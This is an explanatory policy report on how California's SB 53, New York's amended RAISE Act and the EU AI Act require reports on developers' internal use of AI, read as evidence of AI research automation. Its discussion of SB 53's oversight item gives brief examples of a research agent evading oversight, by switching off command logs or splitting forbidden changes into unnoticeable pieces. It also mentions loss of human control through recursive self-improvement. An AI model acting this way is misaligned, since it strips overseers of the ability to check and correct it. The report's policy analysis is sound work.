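# What laws on reporting internal AI use would reveal about the automation of AI research

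## What is research automation, and why look for it in legal reports?

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do work in AI research and development that people did before, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. The companies that build the most capable models pursue it openly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose goal is "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Outsiders cannot watch this work directly. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that require the largest developers to report to public authorities on the dangers of their models, and the two American laws extend that duty to models used inside the company. These reports are among the few sources on how far research automation has gone in which a developer risks a fine for a false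 answer, although lawmakers did not write the rules to measure it.

### From writing code to setting the agenda

AI research has several stages, and a company can automate one while people still do the others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, or it can involve spreading a training run across many machines and stepping in when the run begins to fail.

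The degree of automation depends on how much of this an AI system does and how closely people direct it. At the low end, a researcher decides what to test and AI writes the code. At the next level, AI runs experiments by launching jobs, watching for failures and plotting results, while a person decides each next step. An AI that leads a project starts from a short brief and does most of the work under a person's supervision. An AI that sets the research agenda decides which problems the laboratory should work on.

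Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a finer scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction; at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates its own research on this scale, and placed 26% of it at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. The scale applies to pieces of work, so even an AI working at AL5 may not set the research agenda. For example, a system could find a fault, then write, test and ship a fix with nobody watching, and still have no say in what the company trains next.

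These distinctions matter for how fast research moves. Once Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This fits Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how fast the whole can go. A company where AI writes nearly all the code may therefore still move only as fast as its human reviewers. That limit loosens if AI also reviews the code and chooses the experiments.

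Tests measure what a model can do, not how much work a company has handed over to it. In one benchmark, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and reruns everything to confirm the result. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Yet Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that takes evidence from inside the companies. Chan and colleagues give two reasons why benchmarks are not enough. Tests leave out the frictions of fitting a tool into real work, and most current benchmarks cover software engineering but neglect the rest of the research process, such as deciding which ideas are worth an experiment.

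A model's benchmark scores don't show how much work a company gives it or how closely staff supervise that work. The company may give a capable model little to do, because staff don't trust its output or because its permissions are narrow. Or it may hand over more than the tests justify, with researchers instructing coding agents and no longer supervising what the agents do.

### Internal use and its few traces

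Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases that model. Kwon and Casper define "internal deployment" more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. That definition excludes a model once it is released, even if the company's engineers still use it to build its successor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusive definition for this reason. They count any model that a laboratory uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. The wider definition is more useful for studying research automation, since a released model can automate research just as an unreleased one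 can.

The California and New York laws use the phrase "internal use" without defining it. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. So every team in a company can use a model, and outside testers can evaluate it, before the company has legally deployed it.

After a company releases a model, customers report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of that happens with a model used only inside the company, where, as Kwon and Casper put it, information flows outward only when the company chooses to disclose it. An internal model may not even have a fixed version to ask about, because a company with no customers to satisfy can keep adjusting the model and connecting it to other systems without announcing an update.

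Outsiders also can't learn much about an internal model from its public version. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they may let internal systems read private code, change it and launch training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties could use public sources to estimate research headcount and how computing power is divided. Such estimates might show a company shifting resources from people to machines, but not who decides what the machines work on.

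### Three instruments

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the biggest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime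 that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, so a model doing AI research does not by itself qualify.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Summaries of internal-use assessments will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), and the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

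The EU code is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider that signs the code agrees, among other things, to send a Model Report on each model's uses, risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for new models since 2 August 2026, but must wait another year for models already on the market (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

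### Who is covered

Under both state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a large frontier developer, and must provide the internal-use summaries, if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York at first defined its top tier by computing power, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither the computing test nor the revenue test depends on release, so a company that has begun a large enough training run is already a frontier developer even if the public never sees the model.

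The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and applies no revenue test. The AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in its comparison of the laws. California's figures may change too, because from 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions to keep up with the most advanced models.

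METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers subject to both the European and the state rules. All four have signed the EU's safety chapter, which is the only chapter xAI signed. Meta has declined to sign and must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. The list of signatories does not reliably show who owes the heavier duties, because it includes firms such as Aleph Alpha and Fastweb, while the safety chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models. California keeps no register of the developers its law covers. New York will require a disclosure statement from each large frontier developer. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

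### Less time to respond

Governments have a practical reason to want this information. If AI systems improve the software behind AI systems, the improved systems can make further improvements, and a company with enough computing power can run many copies of an automated researcher day and night. Chan and colleagues point out that those who must respond, including legislatures, courts and workers who need retraining, keep roughly their old pace. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027, about eighteen months later. If research automation doubled the speed of progress, AI would advance as much in those eighteen months as it previously would have in three years.

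It is not yet clear whether automation will speed up research that much. Shortages of computing power and difficulties in adopting new tools could cancel much of the gain. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for a feedback loop is limited, though they find at least some acceleration plausible. They also think that faster research could produce defences sooner, and that automation could give researchers more time to check results. But they worry that safety research may be harder to accelerate than research into new capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. They also warn that if a laboratory needed far fewer researchers, only a handful of people would make decisions about dangerous systems.

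The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three futures that Anthropic distinguishes. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people choose the direction. In the third, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve themselves and people are no longer in charge of the process. A government would have good reason to act differently in each case. To tell the second future from the third, it would have to know who sets the research agenda inside a company, which released products do not reveal.

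The developers do not dispute that outsiders lack information. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "The public needs more information" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). But Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push rivals to automate faster, and that details of how a company uses its models could expose its methods. They would give the public summaries and reserve the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on those who see the fuller version.

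The value of a reporting duty therefore depends on three things. The first is what the developer must report, especially whether a truthful report would distinguish an AI that writes code from one that leads projects or sets the agenda. The second is who receives the report, since a confidential summary in a state office informs the public only if someone there is allowed to share its contents. The third is how much time passes between a change in the company's practice and the day someone outside the company can act on the information.

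## What must developers tell California and New York about internal use?

Both states require large frontier developers to produce two documents that deal with internal use: a public frontier AI framework, which sets out rules, and a confidential internal-use summary, which reports findings. If a company let AI agents take over most of its experiments, its framework might stay the same, but its next summary should reflect the change, provided the company thought it affected catastrophic risk.

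### California's framework

SB 53, which added a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code, includes risks from internal use in its definition of catastrophic risk. Under section 22757.11, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Because the list separates use from deployment, a danger that arises while the company's own staff run a model counts, even if no customer ever uses it. The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

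Section 22757.12(a) requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that applies to its frontier models, with no exception for unreleased ones. The framework must cover ten subjects, two of which explicitly mention internal use.

Item 4 requires the developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". A wide internal rollout therefore calls for the same kind of review as a release. The act does not define "extensively", so each developer decides when the review happens, which could be when twenty engineers start trying the model, when the whole research staff gets access, or when the model is first allowed to launch training runs on its own.

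Item 10 covers how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". An oversight mechanism might be a log of every command the model runs, a second model that checks its code, or a rule that a person must approve each large training run. A research agent would circumvent oversight if it switched off the log or split a forbidden change into pieces too small for a reviewer to notice. This item comes closer to addressing research automation than anything else in SB 53, because the danger grows as staff hand over more work and check less of it. A developer can't assess the danger properly without knowing what its models have access to and who supervises them, but the item doesn't require it to publish those facts.

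Other parts of the framework matter for unreleased models too. The developer must describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies once a model reaches them. It could set one of those thresholds at some level of research automation, but the act doesn't require that. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these procedures.

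The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The legislature chose the subjects and left the content to the companies, so a strict rule and a loose principle can both satisfy the act. A framework has legal weight because the developer must comply with it. If a company writes that its security team must approve any model before researchers connect it to the training cluster, the company has to follow that procedure. A company that writes only that it "considers appropriate controls" commits itself to much less, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the wording general.

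Section 22757.12(b) requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The public would therefore see if a developer relaxed its written rules on internal use, subject to redactions for trade secrets and security. But a developer whose framework never specified how closely people supervise coding agents can loosen that supervision without publishing anything, because the requirement covers only written rules.

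### California's internal-use summary

Section 22757.12(d), a single sentence, requires a large frontier developer to send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its own frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer" and communicated to OES in writing.

A developer may therefore set its own timetable. The default is every three months, and OES does not have to approve a different schedule. The only limit is that the alternative must be reasonable, and the act contains no test of what is reasonable. A developer might choose to report every six months, or whenever it puts a new model to wide internal use. Reporting by event could inform OES sooner than the default, since a company that reports quarterly might start using a powerful model the day after it files and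 not report it for three months. If a developer announced that it would report once a year, OES could object that this was too slow, but the sentence gives it no procedure for doing so.

The sentence ends with "with written updates, as appropriate". This may mean only that a developer should tell OES when its schedule changes, or it may mean that a developer should update the summary between due dates if something important happens. The second reading would make the duty much more useful, because OES would learn of a sudden change without waiting for the next filing. Under either reading, the developer decides what is appropriate.

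The duty covers "any" assessment the company makes of this risk, for each of its frontier models, so the company can't report only the reassuring results. But the duty applies only if there is an assessment to summarise. How often a company makes one, and for which models, depends on its framework.

Section 22757.13 requires OES to set up a channel for these reports, and its wording differs slightly. In the codified text at Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the channel is for summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk". The difference could matter because the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that is already foreseeable and material. A developer that looked into internal use and found no such risk might argue that it had not assessed a "catastrophic risk" and had nothing to send. The wording in section 22757.13 weakens that argument, since an assessment that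 finds no such risk is still an assessment of the potential for one.

The act does not list what a summary must contain, though it does list what must go in the public report that accompanies a release. OES can do little to fill the gap, because the regulations it may adopt under section 22757.13 concern federal standards for incident reporting. A developer on the default schedule should have sent about three summaries since the law took effect in January 2026. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell how detailed they are.

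### Release and internal use

The public report is the transparency report under section 22757.12(c). A frontier developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying means giving a model to a third party, so even a limited release to a few chosen customers triggers the report, although giving the model to an outside laboratory for safety tests does not.

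The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, along with a website and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments for that model, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Companies may put all this in a system card, the long technical document that many of them already publish with a new model. None of these items covers how the company used the model before release.

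Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model in February. Its researchers start using the model every day in March to write code and run experiments, and the company starts selling access to it in September. Before the wide rollout in March, the company should carry out the review that its framework describes. If it assesses the catastrophic risk from that internal use, it sends OES a summary on the next due date, perhaps in April. It publishes a transparency report in September, after its researchers have used the model for six months.

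Now suppose the company also trains a second model that only its own researchers use. The framework still applies to that model, and the company must still send summaries to OES, but it never has to publish a transparency report on the model. The same is true of an internal model that engineers retrain every few weeks, because a substantially modified model needs a new report only when the company deploys it. For models like these, the confidential summary is the only regular, model-related report that SB 53 requires.

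### Where New York differs

New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she wrote in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that lawmakers introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March. The amendment replaces the whole article of law that the original bill created, so descriptions of the June 2025 bill are no longer reliable.

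New York's new text copies most of California's, including the ten subjects for the framework, the definition of "deploy" and the kind of transparency report required at release. The internal-use summary also covers the same topics. The two texts differ in how much control the state has over the reports.

One small difference between the states is in the wording. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework that merely states principles would be harder to defend in New York, so a company that publishes one framework for both states would have to write it to New York's standard.

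Both states require summaries every three months by default and allow another reasonable schedule, but they differ in how a developer gets one. A developer that wanted to report once a year would only have to inform OES in California, while in New York it would have to ask the DFS office for approval. The office could refuse, or agree on condition that the developer also reports whenever it puts a new model into wide internal use.

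The duties in New York's act are in addition to any others, so filing in California doesn't excuse a developer from filing in New York. The two states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, so a developer could probably send the same summary to both offices. If it did, it might file in California on New York's stricter timetable too.

The DFS office can also make rules, which may turn out to be the most important difference. Under section 1429, it can adopt regulations needed to put the act into effect and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would serve safety and transparency. The open-ended list of examples includes information after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the authority as broad.

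The office might be able to use this power to require figures on research automation, but a developer would have grounds to object. Any new requirement has to fit the act's purpose, which concerns catastrophic risk, and a company might argue that the share of code written by AI has no direct bearing on whether a model could cause mass casualties. "May consider" is also weaker than "may impose". The office could reply that it can't judge the risk of a model circumventing oversight without knowing how much work the company has given the model and how closely people check it. That seems a reasonable reading of the act, though no court has ruled on it. If it is right, New York could ask about research automation directly under its existing law, while California would need to pass a new one.

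However, section 1425 of New York's act requires a link between the model and the state, and SB 53 has no matching clause. This limit hardly matters for a commercial model, since any large developer will have customers in New York. A model that a company keeps to itself has no customers, so its link to the state must come from development or operation there. Daily use by a few researchers in a Manhattan office would probably be enough. If all the staff and computers involved were in California, New York's law might not apply, and only OES would receive the summary.

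### New York's disclosure statement

Under section 1428 of New York's act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the DFS office and has paid its share of the costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or any reported information changes materially.

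The statement is mainly about the company. It gives the developer's names and addresses, including each office in New York, and three contacts for inquiries from the authorities. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. The threshold is 50% if the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. None of this reveals how the company uses its models, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", which gives the office a second way to ask for more.

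Filing the statement is more like registering a business than applying for a licence, because the section gives the office no grounds to turn away a developer that files properly and pays. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so anyone will be able to see which companies accept that the law applies to them. In California, outsiders have to work that out from estimates of computing power and revenue. SB 53 does require the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered.

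The department charges the few registered developers the full cost of administering the act, divided among them in proportional shares.

### What New York has put in place

The DFS office is now formally called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment of Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, DFS staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state expected more full-time staff to join in the following weeks and months.

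The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. On the same occasion, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to help the DFS office review companies' frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

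DFS has also issued guidance that developers must file their summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November. Neither New York's statute nor California's sets such a deadline. If the first reporting period is January to March 2027, the first summaries will be due by 30 April. Registration has begun in New York, but no internal-use summary is due yet.

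The statute requires developers to file only a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use. Assessments of the risk from a released model go into the public transparency report. The state's own outline of the act, as WRFA relays it, describes the filings as "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks", which can mislead readers into expecting a full review of every danger from every model.

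Hochul has said she wants to build on the act. The measures under discussion include a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to Spangler. That suggests her administration is willing to use its powers, but an emergency shutdown requirement would not give the state information about who or what is doing a company's research.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
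| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | The developer's frontier models | Only frontier models with a link to New York through development, deployment or operation |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects |
| Review of internal rollout | Part of the decision to use a model "extensively internally" | Same |
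| Internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same |
| Default timing | Every three months | Every three months; DFS guidance allows 30 days after the quarter ends |
| Other timing | Developer chooses a reasonable schedule and informs OES | Developer requests a reasonable schedule and the DFS office must agree |
| Public transparency report | At release to a third party | Same |
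| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years; public list of filers |
| Power to add to the reports | None for OES | DFS office may make rules and consider further reporting duties |
| Position in December 2026 | Summaries due since early 2026 | Registration open; no summaries due yet |

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. Both are called preemption. As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

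Congress came closest to a blanket ban on state AI laws in 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to discourage state laws through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

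In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the order, the White House framework and the proposed statement are not statutes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to preempt state law. The courts have given little guidance so far. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled.

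Political pressure has had more effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a state AI bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill closely resembled SB 53. It had the same computing threshold, placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, and required public safety plans and incident reports. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter shows that the administration opposes frontier transparency laws as well as laws like Colorado's. It could not undo California's existing law, but it may help explain why few states have passed similar ones.

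The more serious threat to the state laws is federal legislation. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would have covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act are both laws of that kind.

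Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Frameworks and internal-use summaries fall under risk transparency. California could still argue that its duties, in force since January 2026, are not "new". Any rule that the DFS office adopted later to widen the summaries would be much more likely to be blocked.

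The industry argues for a single federal law because companies can't sensibly follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that smaller firms would bear the heaviest costs. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. These arguments are weaker against the internal-use summaries, which only very large companies must file. New York also took its definitions from California, so a second filing should add little cost.

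Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected on the same panel to the proposed federal act's three-year ban on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. His point applies to research automation, because a state that noticed a sudden rise in it during the ban could not respond by asking developers new questions.

November's elections have changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She has not yet released the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

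Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that the revised bill would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which they describe as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. Neither state law has such requirements. If Congress passed the bill, a federal report might show more about research automation than the state summaries do.

That is unlikely to happen soon. The present Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. The Democratic majorities also fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto, and a floor that protects stricter state laws is hard to reconcile with the White House's call for a minimal national standard. Even if the bill became law, someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. A state rule might require more frequent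 reports than the federal one but say less about research automation, and a court might then have to decide which protects people more.

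## Does EU law require reports on models used only inside the company?

EU law may require these reports, but the AI Act doesn't clearly say whether it covers models used only inside a company. The California and New York laws do mention internal use. A developer that signs the EU code promises to create a Model Report for the AI Office "before placing a model on the market". If giving a model to the company's own researchers can count as placing it on the market, the report is due when they start using it. Otherwise, it isn't due until the company releases the model, which may never happen.

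The most thorough analysis is *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary. Pistillo thinks the Act can cover most internal use at the big laboratories, but he calls the question open. His reading is probably the better one for the most advanced models, partly because of something the Commission wrote in 2024.

### How a staff tool could count as a product on the market

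The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies headquartered anywhere if they place AI systems on the EU market, put AI systems into service in the EU, or place general-purpose models on the EU market.

Pistillo starts with Article 3(11), which defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". If an American developer builds a coding agent and gives it to engineers in its Paris office, the company has supplied the agent for its own use in the Union, even though no customer has access to it. The Act's definition of an AI system makes no exception for systems that only employees use.

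He then turns from the system to the model inside it. To run experiments, a model needs the company's code, computing power and some way to launch jobs, and by connecting the model to these things the company builds it into a system. According to Recital 97 of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The Act's duties on general-purpose models then apply, and for a company that has signed the EU code, they include the Model Report.

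This last step is weaker than the first because the link from the system to the model is only in a recital, while the rule about own use is in an article. Recitals are part of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles but don't let a recital override one.

Pistillo also considers a more direct reading of the Act, under which a developer places a model on the market simply by giving it to its own engineers. Article 3(10) defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Act doesn't define commercial activity, but the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, takes it to mean supplying goods in a business-related context. An EU regulation on deforestation extends a similar phrase to goods that a trader uses in its own business. Pistillo doubts this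 reading, and the doubts seem justified. Few people would describe a staff tool as "on the market", and the reading would leave almost no difference between two terms that the legislature kept separate.

Finally, he argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company could have duties for a narrow in-house tool but none for its most capable model. He concedes that lawmakers may have intended something like this, since the Act's duties on models are lighter than those on systems.

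Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model can legally be on the market even if nobody outside the company has access to it. The guidelines give examples of placing a model on the market, which the law firm Freshfields lists in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. They include offering the model through a chatbot, a mobile app or a cloud service. The last example is a model that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential for providing a product or service to others or if they affect the rights of people in the Union.

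### The case for leaving internal models out

The wording of Article 2(1)(a) gives developers a good initial argument that the Act doesn't cover models used only internally. The Act applies to systems if they are placed on the market or put into service, but to models only if they are placed on the market. Lawmakers could have added "putting into service" for models and didn't. In *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the law firm Bird & Bird treats placing on the market as the condition for the Act to apply to a model's provider. Both sides can accept that, because they disagree about whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market.

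Developers can also point to Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. A model that writes training code and runs experiments is used for research, so a company might argue that it isn't legally a general-purpose model. But the exclusion ends once the model is placed on the market, and whether internal use counts as placing it on the market is disputed. Recital 97 also limits the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. A company would struggle to meet that test if it also used the model for other work, such as drafting contracts.

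The most serious objection to Pistillo's argument comes from another sentence of Recital 97. Under that sentence, the duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as people's rights are unaffected. A company can rely on this sentence to argue that its internal models are exempt, just as Pistillo relies on another part of the recital to argue that they are covered.

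But the exemption may not be open to the largest developers. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a third condition, that the model must not be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and cites the same recital for it. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model above its threshold of 10^25 operations, and therefore in every model that the California and New York laws cover. Under this condition, a developer could not use the exemption for such a model, however unimportant the internal process, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

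The European Commission uses different wording in a more recent FAQ, where internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least if" the use is essential to a product or service on the EU market or affects the rights of people in the EU. "At least" allows for other cases, including the one in the 2024 answer, but the FAQ does not name them there.

None of this guidance is binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also says the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignored them would be relying on winning in court.

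The EU has amended the Act since Pistillo wrote his chapter in May 2026. The amendment entered into force in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's summary of its proposal for the amendment listed later deadlines for high-risk systems, less paperwork for smaller firms and a bigger supervisory role for the AI Office, but no change to how the Act treats internal use.

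### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any system or model developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks few laboratories that automate their research would qualify. The company must have built the model only for that purpose and must use it only for that purpose, which rules out a model that it also sells. Recital 25 states that other systems used for research stay within the Act, and it deals separately with "product-oriented" research. A company would therefore have to show that its AI was doing science and wasn't developing products.

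The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. He takes two tests from this distinction, the scale of the work and its purpose.

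Applied to AI, the tests would protect some research that laboratories already do. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a flaw into a model to see whether safety training removes it. Others analyze the parts of a small model to find out how it computes its answers. Pistillo would count both as scientific. He would count research as product-oriented if it aimed to get more work out of the company's chips or to fix weaknesses in its current systems through more training. Most research automation aimed at building stronger models would also count as product-oriented.

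Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Large scale can't disqualify a project, since the Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific and around 3,000 people signed the paper in which one of its teams announced the Higgs boson. The EU's data protection law also calls for a broad reading of "scientific research" that includes technological development and privately funded work, and a developer's lawyers would cite that law rather than REACH. A project's purpose is also hard to determine, because an AI system might work out a new learning method as basic science and the company might then build its next generation of models on it.

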